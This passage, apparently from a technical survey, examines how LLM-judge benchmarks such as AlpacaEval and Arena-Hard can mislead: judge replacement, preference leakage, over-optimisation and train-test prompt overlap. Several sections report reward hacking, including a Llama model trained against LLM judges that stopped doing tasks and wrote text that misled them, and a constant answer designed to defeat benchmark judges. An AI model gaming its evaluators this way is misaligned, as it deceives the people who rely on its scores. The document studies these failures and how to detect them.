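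Qu and colleagues may have generated or scored the answers differently from how it was done in 2024. They don't give the generation settings for this test, and a different chat template or length limit could help some models and hurt others. They also don't say whether they applied style control to either version of Arena-Hard, though it is part of the standard protocol for v2.0, according to *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026). Style control would help the SFT model if its answers are shorter and plainer than the other models' answers.

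Small changes to the evaluation setup can change scores substantially, even when the trained model stays the same. *ConfPO* (2025) used a different AlpacaEval configuration of GPT-4 Turbo to test DPO models released by Meng and colleagues. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1 to 18.1 for the Mistral base model and from 26.8 to 36.1 for the instruct model.

It's also possible that the 2024 gains were specific to the old judge. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so preference training may have taught the models habits that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded and GPT-4.1 doesn't. In that case, the preference-trained models' scores should have dropped under GPT-4.1, but they barely fell. The explanation still works if GPT-4.1 also gives small models higher scores in general, because the two effects would cancel for the preference-trained models and only the SFT model's score would rise.

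Other preference-trained models have lost to the models they were trained from. Najafi and Fyshe used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges to compare models directly with their SFT versions. SimPO's win rate peaked at about 41%, and 50% would mean no improvement. The models had about a billion parameters or fewer, though, so the result may have more to do with training very small models than with the judges.

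A difference in setup or scoring seems at least as likely as a difference in what the judges value. Including a well-known model in the same run would have helped distinguish the two. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, scored 22.3 in 2024, far above the SFT model's 3.3. If GPT-4.1 ranked the SFT model above Llama too, a setup mistake would be the most likely explanation.

Several experiments could separate the explanations:

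- Have GPT-4.1 judge the answers behind the 2024 scores, if anyone still has them. If the SFT model stays last, the new answers or the new scoring caused the reversal. If it comes first, the judge did.
- Recalculate the scores from the existing verdicts with and without style control, which needs no new judging.
- Generate new answers from every model with one documented setup, and have GPT-4.1 and a judge from another company compare them with the baseline.
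- Run the code in a sample of programming answers, and have people who don't know which model wrote what compare the rest. If they also prefer the SFT model, the gains in 2024 were probably specific to GPT-4 Turbo.

The old judge may still be available to some developers, since OpenAI says they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

### What other judge replacements have done

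Sometimes a new judge mainly shifts all the scores. Meng and colleagues had both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rate the MT-Bench answers. On the Mistral base model, GPT-4 Turbo rated every method 1.3 to 1.7 points lower than GPT-4 did. First place also changed, from SLiC and R-DPO with GPT-4 to SimPO with GPT-4 Turbo, but the leads were only about 0.1 points.

People often expect newer judges to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with three pairs of open-weight models, which they used to rate machine-learning research proposals. They found three kinds of change, each of which needs a different response:

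| What changes | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The general level of the scores | Qwen 3.6 rated proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the scores, using items that both judges have rated |
| The order of the items | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| The ability to tell items apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

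Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem. The same model could tell good code reviews from bad ones, so a judge has to be tested on the kind of text it will grade.

After a new version of the judge replaced the old one, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Some of this turnover would have occurred even if the same judge had rated the proposals twice. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new version added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

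One suggested check for a new judge uses about 200 calls on a fixed set of items of known quality. In a trial on two pairs of commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while the larger of two DeepSeek models was more lenient than the smaller. After GPT-5.4's scores were adjusted, its disagreements with GPT-5.5 over which proposals passed a cut-off fell from 33% to 19%.

Rescoring SimPO's models on Arena-Hard v0.1 appears to have changed their order. Among the models in the table, SFT went from last to first, so no formula that keeps the old order can convert the 2024 scores into the new ones.

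A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on four datasets with human or reference labels. Moving from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. It also raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes. The other 16 upgrades tested, including all nine between successive MiniMax releases, made no significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

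Running the same judge several times corrects few of its errors. Taking the majority of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time. Combining judges from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), averaging the ratings of three different judge models reduced the average deviation from human ratings of sentiment and toxicity by 35% to 37%. Ten models also marked answers to difficult exam questions. In ambiguous cases, replacing the judge model changed 36.5% of verdicts, compared with 17.5% for changing how detailed the prompt was and 13.5% for changing the reasoning effort. These tasks are simpler than comparing chat answers, so the percentages may not apply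 to chat benchmarks.

Rankings can stay much the same under a new judge when the models' scores are far enough apart or when much of the score doesn't depend on the judge. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, replaced GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The two judges agreed on 81% to 92% of items, and the main ranking hardly changed. But a keyword check graded the unanswerable questions, so the new judge could affect only part of the test. The ranking on answerable questions alone was more sensitive to the judge.

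### JudgeArena

JudgeArena is an open-source program that runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard with any judge the user chooses. Lushtaku and colleagues built it because most benchmarks come with their own code and one fixed commercial judge. If the judge is an open-weight model, researchers can keep a copy that no company can withdraw.

Each run saves the full command, all settings, the software versions and the individual verdicts. It also saves a hash of the judging prompt, which shows whether two runs used the same prompt. These records would have been enough to answer most of the questions about the GPT-4.1 rescoring.

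JudgeArena's scores don't match the old leaderboards, even with the same prompts and baseline answers. Under its standard prompt, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the answer with the higher score wins. In one example run, 3 wins, 23 losses and 2 ties gave a win rate of (3 + 1) / 28 = 14.3%, with each tie counted as half a win and two unreadable verdicts left out. The original Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scripts count verdicts differently. For MT-Bench, JudgeArena reports a win rate against stored GPT-4 answers instead of an average rating.

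The scoring scale can matter too. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) kept the judge, answers and criteria fixed and changed only the numerical scale. The results still differed after conversion to a common range.

Lushtaku and colleagues warn that scores will probably also change between versions of JudgeArena, so users have to rerun every model they want to compare. Another risk is that a researcher could try several judges and report the one that favours their method. The default settings reduce that risk only if people use them. In their own case study, the developers gave the judge each pair of answers in only one order, which leaves position bias uncorrected. JudgeArena can run both orders, and a comparison of training methods should do so.

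### How to compare methods with a new judge

1. Choose one exact version of the judge and check its shutdown date. An open-weight model is safer if the team saves a copy and runs it itself, since a hosted copy can change.
2. Score the SFT model and all the baselines with this judge. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) did this when it switched to Llama 3.3 70B, rerunning the SFT models wherever its setup differed from SimPO's. By Lushtaku and colleagues' estimate, Gemma 4 31B costs about $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts, so judging ten models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would cost about $2.
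3. Add a judge from another model family and report its scores separately. If the two judges disagree about which method is better, the paper should say so. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges can share a bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes with a method that looked only at surface features of the answers.
4. Save the answers, the judge's full output and any verdicts the script couldn't read. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the code recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as wins for answer A and kept no count of them, so nobody can tell how much this affected the results.
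5. Before a judge shuts down, have the old and new judges score the same saved answers. This is the only direct way to find out whether the level or the order of the scores has changed.
6. Never subtract a score given by one judge from a score given by another. SimPO's 20.1 with GPT-4.1 looks like a gain of 16.8 points over the SFT model's 3.3 from 2024. With GPT-4.1 judging both, it is a loss of 6.3 points.

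## Training towards the judge's own preferences

SimPO's results may have changed so much under a new judge because GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback had taught the models habits that mainly the old judge scored highly. Those ratings probably also taught the models to write accurate, clear answers, which people like too, and the benchmarks count both effects as quality.

### Three roles for one model family

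The same family of models can label the training pairs, provide the ratings that a reward model learns from, and judge the test. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used two typical setups, training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. GPT-4 Turbo judged both models. In a third setup, self-rewarding training, the model grades its own answers.

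| Setup | Who labels the pairs | Who judges the test | What they share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | The model family |
| ArmoRM pairs | ArmoRM | GPT-4 Turbo | Possibly GPT-4's ratings, at second hand |
| Self-rewarding training | The model in training | Usually a GPT-4 model | Nothing directly, unless GPT-4's ratings taught the model to grade |

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) trained ArmoRM on 19 objectives from eight datasets and used UltraFeedback as the reference data. If any of the training ratings came from GPT-4, ArmoRM will have learned some of GPT-4's preferences and can pass them on. Replacing GPT-4's labels with ArmoRM's therefore doesn't guarantee an independent test.

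In self-rewarding training, the model answers each prompt several times, grades its own answers, and trains on the best and worst of them, often for several rounds. A habit that the model rates highly can become stronger with each round. An unrelated judge won't necessarily favor that habit, so a benchmark that uses one may reveal the problem.

AlpacaEval 2 has another overlap, because GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also wrote the baseline answers. If it prefers its own answers, every tested model gets a lower score, but the drop is probably smaller for a model that has learned to write like GPT-4.

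### How the overlap raises a score

Suppose a labeller has a mild liking for answers that end with a summary. Here is how that could affect the score of a model whose answers are otherwise exactly as good as the baseline's:

1. The liking enters the pairs. When two answers are equally good and only one has a summary, the labeller picks that one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$.
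2. Training amplifies it. The ideal DPO model multiplies the odds of a summary by $\exp(0.405/\beta)$, which is 58 for $\beta = 0.1$. If the SFT model ended 10% of its answers with a summary, the trained model does so 86% of the time.
3. The judge rewards it. If the judge has the same liking and the baseline answers have no summaries, the win rate rises from 51.0% to 58.6%.

A judge with no preference for or against summaries gives the model a 50% win rate both before and after training. Real training usually doesn't reach the ideal DPO model, so the effect would be smaller, but the example shows how training can turn a 60–40 preference into a habit that appears in most answers.

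If the labeller also prefers correct answers and training makes the model correct more often, people and any competent judge will reward the improvement. A judge related to the labeller will also reward the model for matching the judge's own preferences, so we can't tell from a high score how much of the gain is real.

Training towards a judge can produce real gains. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a post about document retrieval linked to a 2026 workshop paper, reports that systems improved by human standards when they used an LLM judge to rerank their results. It argues that problems arise when most systems do this, because the leaderboard then increasingly ranks them by how closely they match the judge.

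### Experiments on preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the advantage that a model gets when the judge is related to the source of its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the Mistral 7B base model on each set of answers, and had the three source models judge the resulting "students" against each other. On AlpacaEval 2, changing the judge changed the winner:

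| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95% across the two judges. Its win rate is 55.1% when GPT-4o judges, which is 19.9% above that average. Gemini's student has a win rate 16.9% above its own average when Gemini judges. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two relative increases, 18.4%. For two evenly matched students, the score is close to how many percentage points the win rate changes when one judge replaces the other (18.3 here).

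The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the data:

| Relation | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inherited, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inherited, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

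In the inherited case, a Mistral model fine-tuned on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student, so the judge's habits reached the student through an intermediate model. In the same-series case, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the data, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged. The same-series case is the closest match to training on UltraFeedback and testing on AlpacaEval 2.

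All of these results compare GPT-4o with Gemini, and the effect isn't universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen2.5 14B students. The score also measures only how much two judges disagree, so it doesn't show which one is biased. To check this, Li and colleagues had three people compare the answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the raters' majority choices, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama 3.3 least. This may be because model families with a more distinctive style give their students more to copy.

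The most relevant experiment for preference optimisation used DPO. The researchers fine-tuned the model on human-written answers, sampled two of its answers to each prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one. The leakage score was 5.2% on average and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2, far below the 23.6% for SFT on the judge's own answers. A judge evidently passes on less of its style by choosing between a model's answers than by writing answers for it. Training on UltraFeedback's original pairs might cause more leakage, because other models wrote those answers and DPO also teaches the model to write like the preferred ones.

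Even 2.7 points is more than AdaDPO's 1.9-point lead over DPO. But two methods trained on the same pairs both benefit from the leakage, so most of it cancels in the difference between their scores. The leakage can still favour a method that moves the model further towards the labeller's habits. The risk is greater when a paper compares a trained model with its SFT version, or when a new method comes with new training data.

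The judges favoured their students without needing to recognise them. When asked to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as chance or worse. A small classifier trained on the answers named the right source model 82.4% of the time, so the students' style does contain a clear trace of its source. The leakage score between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, and to 9.8% when formatting habits were removed. Questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, showed the least leakage.

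Telling the judge to be impartial doesn't seem to help. On pairs with human labels, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a model from its own side than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points without correction and 18.3 with a warning in the prompt. Estimating the bias on similar held-out comparisons and subtracting it reduced the difference to 7.3.

### Judges and their own families

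A judge may also favour models from its own family, even if they weren't trained on its labels. This bias is hard to measure because the family's answers may also be better. In one experiment, a Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than those of other families, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest, so an unbiased judge would have preferred them too.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged their own and each other's answers to 194 prompts, most of them from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a 7.6-point advantage. Yi's answers were the weakest, but they got the same advantage from their own family's judge. The advantage was 3.4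 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and the average across the four families was 6.7.

Differences in quality don't appear to explain this, since adding human verdicts to the analysis left the effect almost unchanged. The human verdicts were noisy, though, with the two raters agreeing on only 266 of 400 pairs. The size of the effect also depends on which judges are included. Without the Qwen judge, the average advantage fell to 3.7 points.

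One explanation is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. A judge gave tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, because something else about the answers could make them both more predictable and more likely to be favoured.

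Awuni and colleagues point out that 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval 2's top ten. Two versions of one Llama model would both get any advantage a Llama judge gives, so the bias matters less when comparing training methods applied to the same model than when comparing models from different families.

Hiding the models' names is unlikely to solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing who wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, and in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the bias.

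### Over-optimisation

Training towards an imperfect measure can make a model worse even while its score rises. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
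| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Suppose the SFT model writes answer 3 only 1% of the time and the other two equally often. The proxy then looks reliable, because it correctly ranks the two common answers. These are the averages after ideal training with different values of the KL coefficient $\beta$, where a smaller $\beta$ allows the model to move further:

| $\beta$ | Share of answer 3 | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
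| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | Almost 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mainly replaces answer 2 with answer 1, and both the proxy and the true quality rise. Later it replaces answer 1 with answer 3, which raises the proxy slightly and cuts the true quality by more than half. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model apologised persistently until training collapsed.

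The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and supplied the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and measured both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

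$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \quad \text{where } d=\sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the starting model}}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative, $a - b - b\log d$, to zero gives the peak at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier.

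DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. They measured true quality by win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With the weakest constraints, most models peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and the smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the least affected of the three methods.

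In papers that copy the SimPO setup, models usually train for one full pass over the data, so some may have trained past the point where their answers were best. Chat training is broader than summarisation, however, so that point could come later. If GPT-4 labels the pairs and another GPT-4 model judges the test, the scores could also hide the decline, because the judge may keep rewarding habits that make the answers worse for people.

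Training on an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly and does no harm. Errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage, because training moves the model towards those answers. In the simulations of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that was wrong about its top answers looked fine after a little training but failed after more. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result.

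The amount of preference data also limits how much optimisation is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

for $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more true gain and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. By this formula, going from UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs to 600,000 would raise the limit by only about 10%. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, so the formula describes how well training recovers that model's preferences.

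### What happens on the chat benchmarks

In two 2026 studies, researchers followed this process on the benchmarks themselves. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, with a Skywork reward model supplying the reward. It compared its own method, DPPO, with GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 after 150 steps:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
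| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

By step 450, the reward had risen from 36.7 to 45.2 for GRPO and from 51.3 to 70.3 for DPPO, but the AlpacaEval scores had fallen. The paper attributes the fall to reward hacking and reports the scores from step 150. It therefore uses AlpacaEval both to choose when to stop and to score the result, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. DPPO's lead over GRPO is also hard to interpret, because DPPO had raised the reward much more in the same number of steps. GRPO might have done better at a later step.

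Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2026) used LLM judges to supply the reward in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labelled the data used to train these judges and also rated the finished models. Models trained with judges that scored without reasoning first got almost the maximum score from those judges, but their ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

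Both scores kept rising when the training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one Llama 3.1 8B model had stopped doing the tasks and had learned to write text that misled the judges. It still scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

GPT-4.1 judged that test and had no part in the training. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so a judge from another company would have been a stronger check. Two Qwen models trained in the same way scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model.

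### A constant answer with a high score

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "model" that gave the same answer to every prompt. It got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Similar constant answers scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench.

A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has tried to answer the questions. But Zheng and colleagues designed their text to defeat the judge, so their result is weak evidence about ordinary preference training. Constant answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. A DPO run on UltraFeedback has no access to the test judge and is very unlikely to find such a text by accident. Reinforcement learning against a judge is riskier because it tries many answers and reinforces whatever scores well. The Llama model at Meta learned its trick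 this way, without anyone designing it.

### Checking whether a gain is real

The first step is to list which models wrote the training answers, labelled the pairs, supplied the reward model's ratings, wrote the baseline answers and judged the test. Researchers can then add a judge with no known connection to the training data and use both judges to score the model before and after training. If the win rate rises by 12 points with the related judge and 8 with the unrelated one, the 4-point difference may come from leakage, but it could also arise because the judges' scores respond differently to real improvements.

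A crossed experiment can separate these explanations. Researchers train the same starting model twice, once with labels from family A and once with labels from family B, and have both families judge the two models. If each judge favours the model trained on its own labels, leakage is the likely cause. A judge that is merely stricter would lower both models' scores. Researchers should present the answers to each judge in both orders, because position bias can be larger than a family preference. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order changed.

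Human comparisons are the best check on habits that all the judges share. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that each round of evaluation needs fresh human judgments because developers can build any automatic safeguard, including a panel of different judges, into their training. These judgments don't have to cover the whole benchmark. With 200 blind comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, which is enough to expose a 20-point gain in judge scores that people don't see, but not to confirm a 2-point gain. Reading even a few dozen answers would have revealed the problem with Meta's Llama model.

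Developers can catch over-optimisation earlier by saving the model at regular intervals and scoring each version on separate development prompts with an unrelated judge. If the training reward keeps rising while that score stalls or falls, they should go back to an earlier version. Tracking the KL divergence alone may miss the problem. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. Its reward rose over the same steps, and the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

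## Overlap between training prompts and test prompts

A model can also gain on a benchmark because its training data contains the test prompts, or prompts very like them. Take one of AlpacaEval's instructions, "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression". Training data can overlap with it in three ways:

- an identical prompt, copied word for word
- a reworded prompt, such as "Why did the world economy collapse after 1929?"
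- a prompt of the same kind, such as "Discuss the causes of the First World War"

Preference pairs can leak information about a chat test even though chat prompts have no answer key. Each pair shows the model which of two answers a rater preferred, and a judge related to that rater will probably prefer the same kind of answer in the test.

### Where the prompts come from

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's questions themselves. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard take their prompts from collections that developers can also train on:

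| Benchmark | Source of the prompts | Public training data from the same source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | Test sets of Self-Instruct (252), Open Assistant (188), Koala (156), Anthropic's helpful dialogues (129) and Vicuna (80) | Open Assistant, HH-RLHF |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | Chatbot Arena | Chatbot Arena Conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Wild-Hard-Auto | WildChat | WildChat |

Dubois and colleagues chose AlpacaEval's mixture of prompts by comparing it with real requests to a demo chatbot. They couldn't publish those requests for privacy reasons. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard's filters on 150,000 WildChat prompts to make Wild-Hard-Auto, a separate 250-prompt benchmark. The creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0 also come from Chatbot Arena, according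 to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026).

Training on prompts from one of a benchmark's sources doesn't always raise the score. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO separately on HH-RLHF, which is one of AlpacaEval's sources, and on WebGPT, a set of factual questions that isn't. In the matching runs with their largest reward model, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 40.9% for both.

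UltraFeedback's prompts come from UltraChat, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct, TruthfulQA, FalseQA and FLAN, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025). None of these is a direct source of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. But ShareGPT consists of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and people ask many chatbots the same questions, so some of its prompts could still match test prompts.

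### How to search for overlap

Researchers usually check for overlap by searching for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both texts. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues counted a token in the test prompt as matched if it belonged to an 8-gram that also appeared in the training prompt. They counted the two prompts as overlapping if more than half of the test prompt's tokens matched. The search ignores the answers because developers often generate new answers to old prompts.

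Suppose the test prompt is "Write a short email to my landlord asking for permission to keep a small dog in the flat", which has 18 words. Counting words as tokens, two training prompts give these results:

| Training prompt | Longest shared sequence | Share of test prompt matched | Overlap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a short email to my landlord asking for permission to paint the kitchen | 11 words | 11/18 = 61% | Yes |
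| Draft a brief message asking my landlord whether I can have a small dog | 3 words | 0% | No |

The search flags a different request and misses the reworded one. A search for 13-grams would flag neither.

Searches for shared n-grams can also miss short prompts. "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression" has seven words, so a search for 8-grams or 13-grams would miss even an exact copy unless it had a special rule for short prompts. Many AlpacaEval instructions are this short. *Optimsyn* (2026) combines searches for identical passages, 5-grams that cover more than 30% of the test prompt, and embeddings with a similarity above 0.85.

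An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning, so two prompts can have similar embeddings without sharing any words. It is hard to choose a similarity threshold that catches rewordings but not prompts that are merely on the same subject. Lambert and colleagues tried embeddings but went back to n-grams because they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) warns that texts about computer security tend to have similar embeddings, which can inflate estimates of overlap.

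### How much overlap searches find

Lambert and colleagues found large parts of AlpacaEval in three public datasets:

| Training set | Share of AlpacaEval found | Approximate number of instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 46.5% | 374 |
| ShareGPT | 19.2% | 155 |
| OpenAssistant 2 | 18.3% | 147 |

That overlap is unsurprising because Open Assistant supplied 188 of the instructions. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from LMSYS's chatbot websites, and many visitors may have pasted in well-known test questions.

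The team left all three datasets out of Tülu 3. They counted a training set as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test, which means 17 instructions for AlpacaEval. They dropped the whole set if the overlap was with a test kept out of development. If it was with a development test, they also dropped the set unless that made the model significantly worse, in which case they removed only the matching prompts. Repeated rounds of removal slightly lowered the model's scores, possibly because some earlier scores were inflated, because the removed data was useful, or both.

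*UltraFeedback* (2023) searched its data for 13-grams shared with AlpacaEval and two other test sets, and removed 48 samples. It didn't check other benchmarks thoroughly and advised users to do so. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tülu 2 paper, reports that UltraFeedback used prompts from TruthfulQA, one of Tülu 2's tests. Neither UltraFeedback's search nor Tülu 3's covered Arena-Hard, which didn't exist when UltraFeedback came out and wasn't one of Tülu 3's tests.

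Prompts generated by a language model can still overlap with test prompts. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes about 5,000 generated prompts in its training data that may overlap with RewardBench, a test for reward models. RewardBench's developers suspect that the Llama model that generated these prompts had been trained on the test's prompts.

### What the searches miss

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates". These are examples worded differently from a test item but close enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They retrieved the texts with the most similar embeddings, then had a Gemini model decide which were duplicates. For MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, they found at least one duplicate of every test item.

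They then ran standard searches on the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the duplicates of CodeForces problems and 0.6% of those of MBPP tasks. A report that its training data passed an n-gram check is therefore almost no evidence against reworded prompts. (The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of another test, ZebraLogic, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.)

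To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and tested it on both halves:

| Training data | Accuracy on the copied half | Accuracy on the other half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| Rewritten copies | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| The most similar texts that weren't duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 |

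The model improved just as much on problems it hadn't seen copies of in training. It trained on worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have learned how to approach this type of problem. Its score on a related set of detective stories didn't change, but this is weak evidence that the skill doesn't transfer, because the set was so hard that the model scored close to chance. Training on rewritten copies of the programming tasks also raised the score on a different programming test from 55.3 to 67.0, so some of the training taught a broader skill.

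In a more realistic experiment, rewritten copies made up 5% of 10,000 training examples. Compared with training on clean data, they raised accuracy on the other half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points for three models. But all of these tests have right and wrong answers, and the effect may differ when an LLM judge compares two chat answers.

### Training on Chatbot Arena data

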